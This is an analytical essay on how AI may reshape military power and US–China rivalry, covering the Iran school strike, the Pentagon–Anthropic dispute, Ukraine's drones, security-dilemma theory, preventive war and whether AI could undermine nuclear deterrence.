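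Officials and former military leaders disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that bad intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said AI helped with targeting, but he believes a person made the final decision.

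Bloomberg's sources and Semafor's could both be right. Maven might have recommended a target that people had put on the list years earlier and never corrected. In that case the failure began with the data, and AI moved an old mistake along faster. But nobody has established this publicly. It is also unclear what the last reviewers saw, how long they had, and whether Claude, which Maven reportedly used at the time, played any part. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by October 23, according to EconoTimes.

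The war is mixed evidence about military power. The American military clearly adopted AI targeting at scale, and well before the 2050s, but it is less clear whether this helped it win. Ferguson thinks AI is transforming warfare, but he also thinks the United States lost.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a military struggling to adopt AI it already had. According to Pentagon officials in the New York Times report, Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and only two restrictions were left by February. Anthropic still would not allow the use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the government how to use its missiles, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain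 risk," which barred it from military use.

The government then began reversing its decisions. About two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, used it despite the blacklist, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The agency used the model to test American military networks for weaknesses and to look for openings in foreign ones. A former senior official told the New York Times that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament." In June the administration barred foreigners, including some of the engineers who had built the model, from using it, then lifted the ban two weeks later. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September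 1, but within a month it told them they could wait.

The courts added to the confusion because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws. On August 27, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

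This is organizational friction, although it fits Horowitz's theory only loosely. The admirals who defended battleships were protecting their careers, whereas Hegseth and Anthropic were fighting over who sets the rules for a product both considered useful. Ding and Dafoe's argument fits better. When a technology develops mainly in civilian industry, the military depends on companies it does not control, but it can replace any one of them if the industry is large. Unlike Russia in 1914, the Pentagon had other suppliers. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told Vincent in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months before.

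It is hard to judge how much the break with Anthropic hurt the Pentagon. In March, some officials thought the United States was probably six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense and credited Anthropic for much of this, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). If they were right, dropping the company should have hurt. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he is not a neutral judge, because he had negotiated for the Pentagon before the break, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models.

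### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the strongest example of a smaller country gaining from cheap technology. Ferguson reports that it makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. In 2025 it carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes, a third of them against soldiers, and in May 2026 it hit about 180,000 targets. Drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and the front line has become a zone about 20 miles wide where people survive only briefly. Several of these figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has reason to publish high numbers.

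The figures also don't break drones down by type, so nobody can tell from them how much of Ukraine's success comes from autonomy and how much from the large number of cheap drones. Many drones still depend on a human pilot and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Cheap onboard chips let software do some of the flying and aiming, so the drone needs the link less. According to Air Force Times, the Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. Ukraine also uses AI to find targets in satellite images, drone video and the feeds of hacked security cameras.

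Adoption-capacity theory explains the overall pattern well. Russia has a far larger economy and mass-produces drones too, so money does not account for the difference. Ukrainian manufacturers work directly with combat units and change their products within weeks, while Ferguson considers the Russian military slow and corrupt.

Ukraine is a harder case for Ding and Dafoe because a few years of war changed how both armies fight. They could answer that drones are one application, like naval radio in 1914, and that AI has yet to transform supply, command and industry. That answer is fair, but it means their theory could not be refuted for a long time. A better test would be whether AI improves many different military tasks in several countries by the mid-2030s, which would show that the timetable based on electricity is too slow.

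### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists expect AI to define the next era of war. They describe a progression from mechanized forces to "informationized" ones, built around computers and networks, and then to "intelligentized" ones (*zhinenghua*), which use AI in everything from logistics to command. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon." Horowitz suggests that autocracies have an extra reason to want intelligentized forces, because leaders who distrust their own people may prefer to hand some decisions to algorithms.

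The best public evidence of what the Chinese military buys comes from its contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The purchases ranged from autonomous vehicles to software that predicts when equipment will break. That breadth is roughly what Ding and Dafoe would expect, since they think many small improvements will matter more than "trump card" weapons designed to counter American strengths. They also cite the analyst Elsa Kania, who sees a lasting Chinese interest in such weapons. But the contracts reveal little about how the military uses what it buys, and they are six years old.

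China's industrial advantage is easier to see. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to build 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, and he says China leads the world in software for controlling swarms. Chinese companies have flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. By comparison, a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. The production figures are not directly comparable because most Chinese drones are not weapons, and light shows don't test how swarms perform under jamming or enemy fire. Still, factories that make civilian drones can be switched to military production. It is unknown whether Chinese officers would trust AI in battle, and they have little chance to find out without a war.

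### Will AI reorder military power?

Ferguson makes the strong case that AI will become military power, arguing that no staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day and no human can react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles. AI already beats people at navigating, identifying targets and evading defenses, and chips are getting cheap enough to put it in every drone. Removing the crew also improves weapons, because a drone can be smaller and cheaper than a crewed aircraft, and disposable. Once one side fights this way, tanks and carriers become expensive targets.

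He expects power to depend on drone factories, AI and computing, training data, and the ability to organize all of these despite resistance from established interests. He sees China as the likely main winner, Western Europe and Russia as losers, and the American position as undecided. He rejects the idea that drones favor small countries, arguing that Ukraine and Iran did well only because their larger opponents were incompetent.

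One objection is that adoption limits all of this, and Ferguson partly concedes it by calling political and organizational ability "perhaps most important" among his four conditions. But his claim that the United States could have won in Iran by deploying tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day assumes that the Pentagon could have built the factories, trained the crews and rewritten its doctrine in time. Horowitz would doubt that, as would Ding and Dafoe. Ferguson's explanation for small countries' success is also too convenient. If every great power that loses to a smaller one was incompetent, no war could be evidence that AI favors small countries.

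His argument about the direction of change is stronger than his argument about its speed. The wars of the last few years strongly suggest that AI will change the military balance, and leading militaries may well be the slowest to notice. But an advantage that depends on reorganizing an army will probably go to whichever country reorganizes first, and neither drone production nor model rankings show in advance which country that will be.

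### How regional wars spread military AI

Wars between smaller states, or between a great power and a smaller one, show foreign governments what works, and they buy or copy it. The participants learn things they could not learn from a manual, such as how to keep a drone working under jamming. Great powers also learn from these wars. The United States tested autonomous weapons in Ukraine, some of them on jet skis, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

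Kempkey and colleagues have made the most systematic study of how conflicts other than wars between great powers add to the dangers of AI. They ask whether these conflicts really matter far less than great-power wars, as most research assumes. They think such conflicts probably speed up military AI competition. Military know-how can also reach criminals. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. So far, though, such groups have gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

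Regional wars can also draw great powers in. Kempkey and colleagues break that risk into four factors:

risk = rate of regional wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, but small changes could matter. If the chance of successful de-escalation fell from 95 to 90 percent and nothing else changed, the risk would double. They worry that AI will lower that chance by leaving leaders less time to decide and filling the information they rely on with fakes. They judge the direction of each effect, not its size. Their judgments also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

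Some smaller states are trying to build their own AI. The Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that countries increasingly see dependence on foreign AI as a weakness, and that more of them are seeking alternatives, even ones that perform less well. This could fragment the industry and make it harder for either Washington or Beijing to dominate. Horowitz expected something similar if civilian AI proved good enough for military use. Ding and Dafoe would expect most of these efforts to produce a few good weapons but no general military transformation.

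## The security dilemma between AI powers

A state that adopts military AI only to protect itself can still frighten its rivals, and their response may leave it less safe than before. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic account of how this dilemma arises and what makes it more or less severe.

### How fear produces competition

Jervis starts from anarchy. Two governments may both be content with the world as it is, but neither can bind its successors, so each has to prepare for the other to change. People can protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states have fewer options of this kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain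 objected that the fleet could only be meant for attacking Britain.

Robert Jervis compares the states' choice to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all work together to trap a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A hunter who doesn't trust the others will therefore chase the rabbit first, even though he would prefer the stag. The dilemma is driven mainly by fear of being cheated, so states that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. Americans argued over this before building the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country could tolerate the Soviets getting the bomb first, while supporters predicted catastrophe. The disagreement over whether a lead in AI would be decisive is much the same.

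Alex Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game, each side would rather arm while the other holds back, so in a single round a player has reason to cheat even if it fully trusts the other to show restraint. In a stag hunt, that trust is enough for both to cooperate. Capri writes that both countries would be safer with restraint but speed up to avoid falling victim to each other, a description that fits the stag hunt at least as well.

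Misunderstanding makes the problem worse. Leaders who know their own weapons are defensive tend to assume the rival knows it too, so they take any objection as a sign of bad intentions. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so wary of needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

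### Four worlds

The dilemma's severity depends partly on the offense-defense balance, or how cheap and easy attack is compared with defense. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If it can spend less, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the build-up levels off, as in Richardson's model when the states react weakly. He also asks whether, given the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to wait. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, concentrate on cost. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

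The severity of the security dilemma also depends on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that builds a line of forts makes itself safer without threatening its neighbors, because forts cannot be used to invade. Most weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The table combines the two questions into Jervis's four worlds, with AI examples added as illustrations.

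| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: a state cannot protect itself without threatening others, and striking first pays. *Example: a small swarm of armed drones* | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe. *Example: software that keeps supply trucks running* |
| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Offensive build-ups give warning. *Example: AI-guided interceptors protecting a ship* | Doubly stable: states can defend themselves cheaply without alarming anyone. *Example: AI that watches fixed border sensors* |

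These placements depend on how a military uses the technology. Logistics software helps an army advance as well as hold its ground, though it does little to weaken a prepared defense. Interceptors around a ship threaten nobody's territory, but a nationwide shield against nuclear missiles would alarm a rival. Nuclear rivals deter each other because each could destroy the other's cities in retaliation. A state that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so Jervis counts the shield as an offensive weapon in nuclear strategy.

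A frontier model can fall in every cell of the table, because the same model could help plan supplies, guide interceptors, coordinate a swarm and watch a border. A rival that knows only that an army has the model cannot tell what the army uses it for, so cautious planners will assume the most threatening use.

Mistaken beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can be dangerous. In 1914, European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage and that whoever mobilized first would win quickly. Machine guns and trenches in fact favored the defense so strongly that, in Jervis's view, leaders who understood this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Nobody knows yet whether AI favors offense or defense overall. When Hegseth wrote that "speed wins," he meant adopting AI quickly, not striking first, but commanders who believe the faster side wins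 have a reason to move early in a crisis.

### How the balance changes with scale

The balance between offense and defense can shift even if weapons stay the same and both sides grow equally. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a simple model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

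If each side has one division, the defender can put only a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker loses 0.2 divisions breaking through, and the remaining 0.8 gets in. With two or three divisions on each side, 1.2 divisions get in. With four, 0.8 gets in, and with five, none do, because the defender now has half a division at every point and the attacker would lose a full division overcoming it. As both forces grow, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps, until the defender has enough troops to close them. The model omits reinforcements and other factors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in more realistic versions and in a model of attackers and defenders searching for software flaws.

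Defenders do not always catch up as both sides add weapons. Interceptors sometimes miss, and they get in one another's way when too many are in the air. If each interceptor stops its missile half the time and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 50. Drones may be different because a defensive drone can hover near its target and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected larger swarms to help attackers at first, and thought it plausible but far from certain that defenders would eventually have enough drones to cover the airspace.

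The war in Ukraine complicates that forecast. Drones have made the front line there so deadly that they seem to favor the defender on land, much as machine guns did in 1914. The forecast was about destroying targets such as ships, which is easier than taking territory, so the same drones can favor attack at sea and defense on land.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI often favors attackers. An engineered virus could spread long before anyone developed a cure, and someone attacking a power grid needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked. The virus example is hard to rebut, but the power grid example is weaker if AI lets defenders find nearly every flaw first. However, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a case in which a defender's early advantage shrinks as the defender invests more in AI.

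The largest offensive advantage may not be the most harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and any war is large. A very large advantage makes war more likely but also shorter and cheaper. This offers little reassurance about nuclear powers, because their shortest war could also be their most destructive.

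### Restraint or firmness

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that in the spiral model, states that want only security drive each other into competition. In the deterrence model, at least one state wants to expand, and signs of weakness encourage it.

The two models call for opposite policies. In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening it economically and politically. If the rival is insecure rather than greedy, those measures may confirm its fears. For AI, restraint could mean easing chip controls or holding back some autonomous weapons, and firmness would mean tightening the controls and building faster. The United States could lose its lead if it shows restraint and China is expansionist, but if China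 is acting out of fear, firmness could create the race that Washington says it is already in.

### Two readings of China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China is revisionist, meaning it wants to overturn the existing international order. They say that it is planning to invade Taiwan and has a long record of evading its trade commitments. They expect China to sign limits on AI and then break them, catching up while the United States complies. They therefore want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They also criticize the 2026 American defense strategy for claiming, without evidence, that a "decent peace" with China is possible.

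Their best evidence concerns Taiwan. If China is preparing to take the island by force, its neighbors have good reason to fear it, whatever it intends to do with AI. China's support for AI limits is weaker evidence. Dodge and Hochberg point out that slowing everyone else down would help China because it is behind. But any country that is behind would like the leader to slow down, whether it wants to expand or just feels unsafe.

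*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a developing spiral in which China, which may not be racing now, could feel compelled to start if the American belief in a race takes hold. The article adds that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's push to make its own chips, which sped up after the American restrictions, looks like the beginning of a spiral, but it is not conclusive evidence of one, because an expansionist China would have replaced the chips too.

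### Two readings of the United States

American leaders mostly describe themselves as defending against a threat, and some of their behavior supports this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the US government repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on crushing its rival would be unlikely to do that, although commercial motives could also explain it.

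Chinese officials may see American AI policy as a threat. The White House openly seeks technological dominance, the United States has tried to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and in 2026 it used AI targeting in a war against Iran. Jervis describes a similar dispute at the London naval conference of 1930. Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans would accept only 60. A Japanese spokesman said the 60 percent limit would allow the United States to attack, so by insisting on it the Americans suggested that they wanted to keep that option. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion from American efforts to keep a lead in AI. American officials might answer that only a lead keeps them safe from an authoritarian rival, but a lead can look threatening to China even if the United States seeks it for safety.

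### What would tell the readings apart

Each country can judge the other's intentions partly by what it builds. Jervis pointed out that a state with no wish to attack could choose not to develop ways to hunt its rival's missile submarines. If either country used AI mainly to find such submarines or to build a national missile shield, its rival would have reason to suspect more than self-defense. Landing ships for crossing the Taiwan Strait would be more worrying than missiles that protect the Chinese coast. Such signs are not conclusive, since a navy may, for example, study submarine hunting to learn how to hide its own submarines.

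A rival's response to concessions is probably a better test of its motives, because an insecure state should relax when it has less to fear. Suppose Washington eased one restriction on chip exports and offered to ease more if China held back a particular autonomous weapon. An insecure China would have reason to reciprocate, while an expansionist one would probably take the chips and keep building the weapon. China could test the United States by proposing equal limits on both countries and seeing whether Washington would give up part of its lead to get them. Jervis recommends breaking large bargains into small steps, so that a state loses little each time its trust is misplaced.

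Any test of whether a state's motives are defensive may fail for Taiwan, because people can agree on what China is doing there and still disagree about whether it is defensive. Beijing regards the island as part of China and could see an invasion as preventing a loss, while Taiwan and the United States would see it as a conquest. States can also seek both security and expansion. Jervis thought it somewhat misleading to ask whether Germany fought in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, because its leaders believed attacking was the best way to do both.

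### When a build-up makes sense

Scholars have long disagreed about whether arms races cause wars or prevent them. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, instead asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If it is, the state should arm even if its rival responds, and a later war does not prove that arming was a mistake. An arms race is dangerous when states arm even though restraint would have served them better.

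Being weaker than a rival is not enough to justify a build-up. Glaser explained in GW Research that distance makes a country harder to attack, especially across water, and that nuclear weapons can let a state deter a much richer and stronger one. The United States and China are separated by an ocean and both have nuclear weapons, so neither needs the better AI to avoid being conquered. Each needs a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack. Jervis argued that a state can protect this ability for far less than its rival spends trying to destroy it.

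The case for arming is stronger because the United States might choose to defend Taiwan, and forces that can fight near the Chinese coast will alarm China whatever their purpose. It is also stronger because AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles. If that became likely, falling behind would be far more dangerous, and a state might even consider attacking before its rival was ready. However, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep these weapons hidden even from a superintelligence.

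By Glaser's standard, it makes sense for both countries to spend on protecting their nuclear forces and communications. There is also a reasonable case for defensive weapons around Taiwan, such as mines and short-range drones. Seeking dominance is harder to justify on security grounds unless a lead in AI would be decisive, in which case nearly any amount of haste can look rational to both sides.

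### What AI adds to the dilemma

Naval negotiators in 1930 could count cruisers, but AI "escapes easy counting," as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* puts it, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. The measured size of the American lead, for example, depends heavily on who chooses the tests. Governments that rely on different tests could each enter a crisis believing that they would win.

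AI is also dual-use, so knowing that a country has a powerful model reveals little about its plans. Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory." (They disclose that Claude drafted most of that part of their paper.) Even research meant for defense can help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which people can use to repair a system or break into it. States can agree to ban offensive weapons when they can distinguish them from defensive ones, but they cannot ban a frontier model's offensive capabilities separately from its defensive ones.

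Software can also change overnight. Jervis thought that if states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states would have time to respond to a planned attack, because the attacker would first have to build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. But the Pentagon has already integrated a new commercial model within days, and a software update could turn scouting drones into a coordinated attack force without any change visible to satellites.

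But an update cannot produce drones, ammunition or landing ships. A country preparing for a major war would still have to build them, and its rivals would probably notice. The warning would be clearest for landing ships, because they have few civilian uses on the scale an invasion needs. It would be much less clear for drones, because most drones made in China are not weapons.

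## Power shifts and the incentive to attack first

A country that is safe now may still attack a rival it expects to become much stronger. Such a preventive attack is probably the most direct way that competition over AI could lead to war between the United States and China. Power has usually shifted between countries over decades, as their populations and industries grew. If AI systems began to improve themselves, power might shift within months, and the country falling behind would have to decide quickly whether to accept a weaker position or attack.

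### Rising and declining powers

In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is safest when one state is clearly the strongest, contrary to the common view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. According to his power transition theory, weaker states know they would lose a war, and the strongest already has the international order it wants. The risk of war rises when a challenger that dislikes this order becomes as powerful as the leading state. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and Organski's followers say this was because Americans wanted to change little of the existing order.

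Organski expected the challenger to start the war. But a state whose power is growing can usually do better by waiting, so later scholars such as Dale Copeland expected the declining state to start it instead. On Copeland's account, German leaders went to war in 1914 because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat.

Graham Allison of Harvard University made the idea famous as the "Thucydides trap," after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's challenge to Portugal in the late fifteenth century, America's rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

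Critics object most to how Allison chose his cases. Nobody has a complete list of power shifts, and a shift that ended in a great war is much easier to notice than one that passed quietly. If Allison missed only eight peaceful shifts, the rate of war would be 12 in 24, or half, instead of three-quarters. Some of his wars are also doubtful examples. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its economy was far smaller than that of the United States, so it was not close to displacing the leading power. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s largely because the Ottoman Empire was weakening. The Cold War is his only case with nuclear weapons on both sides, which makes it the closest match for the United States and China.

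AI could also reverse the roles in Allison's account, in which China is the rising power and the United States the ruling one. American companies lead at the AI frontier. If they developed self-improving AI first, American power would suddenly rise, and China would have the declining state's reason to attack.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

A shift in power does not explain a war by itself, because war destroys lives and wealth, and there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state might promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this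 and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

A small example shows when it would. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as control of a sea lane. The rising state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2. Fighting costs the declining state c, and it values a gain in the second period at d = 0.9 of the same gain today. If it attacks now and wins, it keeps the prize in both periods, so attacking is worth

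(1 − p1)(1 + d) − c

If it waits, the most it can hope for is the whole prize in the first period. In the second, the rising state will offer only as much as its rival could get by fighting, which is 1 − p2 − c, or nothing if that number is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d · max(0, 1 − p2 − c)

The declining state attacks if the first value is larger. In the table, the assumed probability that the rising state would win a war today is p1 = 0.3.

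| | p2 | c | Attacking is worth | Waiting is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.09 | Attack |
| Smaller shift, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.27 | Wait |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Wait |

When the shift in power is large and war would do little damage, the declining state would wait rather than attack if it could rely on a promise of about 26 percent of the prize in the second period. But by then the rising state could offer as little as 10 percent without provoking a war, and both states know this.

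The war with high losses roughly represents a nuclear war. With these numbers, the declining state never attacks once losses from war exceed 0.33, however strong its rival will become.

That result depends on the loss being temporary. If the second period instead lasts forever, everything after today is worth 9 rather than 0.9. Even with a war cost of 0.5, attacking is now worth 6.5 and waiting only 2.35, and only a cost above 6 would deter the declining state. The cost of a nuclear war could easily be that high. Still, leaders who believed they were about to lose their independence permanently would accept far more risk than leaders who expected a decade of weakness.

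The clearest historical test of whether a power shift leads to preventive war is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States knew it would lose the monopoly, and some prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favored attacking the Soviet Union first. The government did not attack, even though the coming shift in power was large, partly because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

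The example also assumes that everyone knows p2. Real leaders have to guess it, and with AI they would be guessing about a technology that nobody has built yet.

### The case for a decisive advantage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that self-improving AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. A country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could answer them, and this speed would matter more than any particular weapon. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for the stage at which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI. They also argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because the United States would have to keep its promise even though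 no one could ever again threaten it.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four kinds:

- weapons and cyberattacks that other states cannot defend against
- defenses that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of power
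- tools for manipulating a rival's politics

Several objections concern how long a lead would last. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that a lead of months could be decisive, but this does not address the claim that a recursion would make the lead much larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions another objection, that spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its edge. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for one of them to reshape the world before the others catch up. They also think a leader would be too unsure of its lead to gamble on it.

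James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that inventions would turn into power so quickly, since even a brilliant AI design for drone swarms would need factories and trained units. His argument is strong for drones and missile shields but weaker for cyberweapons, which need no factory.

### Could AI end nuclear deterrence?

A country cannot dominate a nuclear-armed rival unless it can escape nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI might make this possible by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. Fearon answers such warnings in his chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution."

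Fearon starts from an observation by the strategist Thomas Schelling. Until nuclear weapons existed, an attacker generally had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it. With nuclear weapons, even a losing state can destroy its enemy's cities. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

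To undo this, AI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a country has 40 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 40 is only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, which leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to fire. The attacker also would not know the 99 percent figure, because it could never rehearse the attack against the real target. Thousands of parts and people would have to work together on the first attempt, without the daily use that allows an air traffic system to be improved.

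The defender can also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software. Each added decoy makes the calculation harder. No AI can predict a plan that a general chooses by flipping a coin in private, at least until the order goes out. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

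A state could also use cyberattacks to disarm a rival by disabling the systems that command its nuclear forces. Fearon proposes separating those systems more strictly from outside networks. Even a successful attack would probably disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A perfect defense looks even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm missile defenses. An enemy could also bypass them, for instance by releasing underwater drones near a port or smuggling in small bombs along drug-trafficking routes. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, at least partly because it worried about American defenses against missiles.

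The RAND Corporation's recent work on conventional war points in a similar direction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, including Geist (2026), treat the contest between hiding and finding as one of four that AI will reshape. Their recommendations to the US military include using AI for deception. An AI that helps one country search for launchers can help another decide where to put decoys.

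Fearon's case still has gaps. His conclusion applies to states whose nuclear forces are "well-postured," and states need time to get them that way. A country that suddenly became much better at finding submarines could have an advantage for some years while its rival built decoys and dispersed its forces. Fearon also acknowledges that some ways of restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous, such as programming missiles to need no contact after launch or hiding bombs in advance inside an enemy's territory.

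An attacker might also settle for less than a perfect strike. If it expected to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, even an imperfect missile shield might seem able to stop the rest. President Trump announced such a shield, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. Fearon doubts that many leaders would think the gains from such a gamble were worth the risk to their own cities. That seems right for an attack planned in peacetime, but it is less certain in a crisis, when a leader may believe that the other side is about to fire anyway.

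Some writers think that people who try to judge whether AI could disarm a nuclear power underestimate superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat gorillas. Fearon replies that if AI may have any power consistent with the laws of physics, no policy makes much sense. Racing to get it first would be foolish too, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He gives good reasons to doubt the specific methods people have proposed for defeating nuclear deterrence, but he does not show that a superintelligence could never defeat it.

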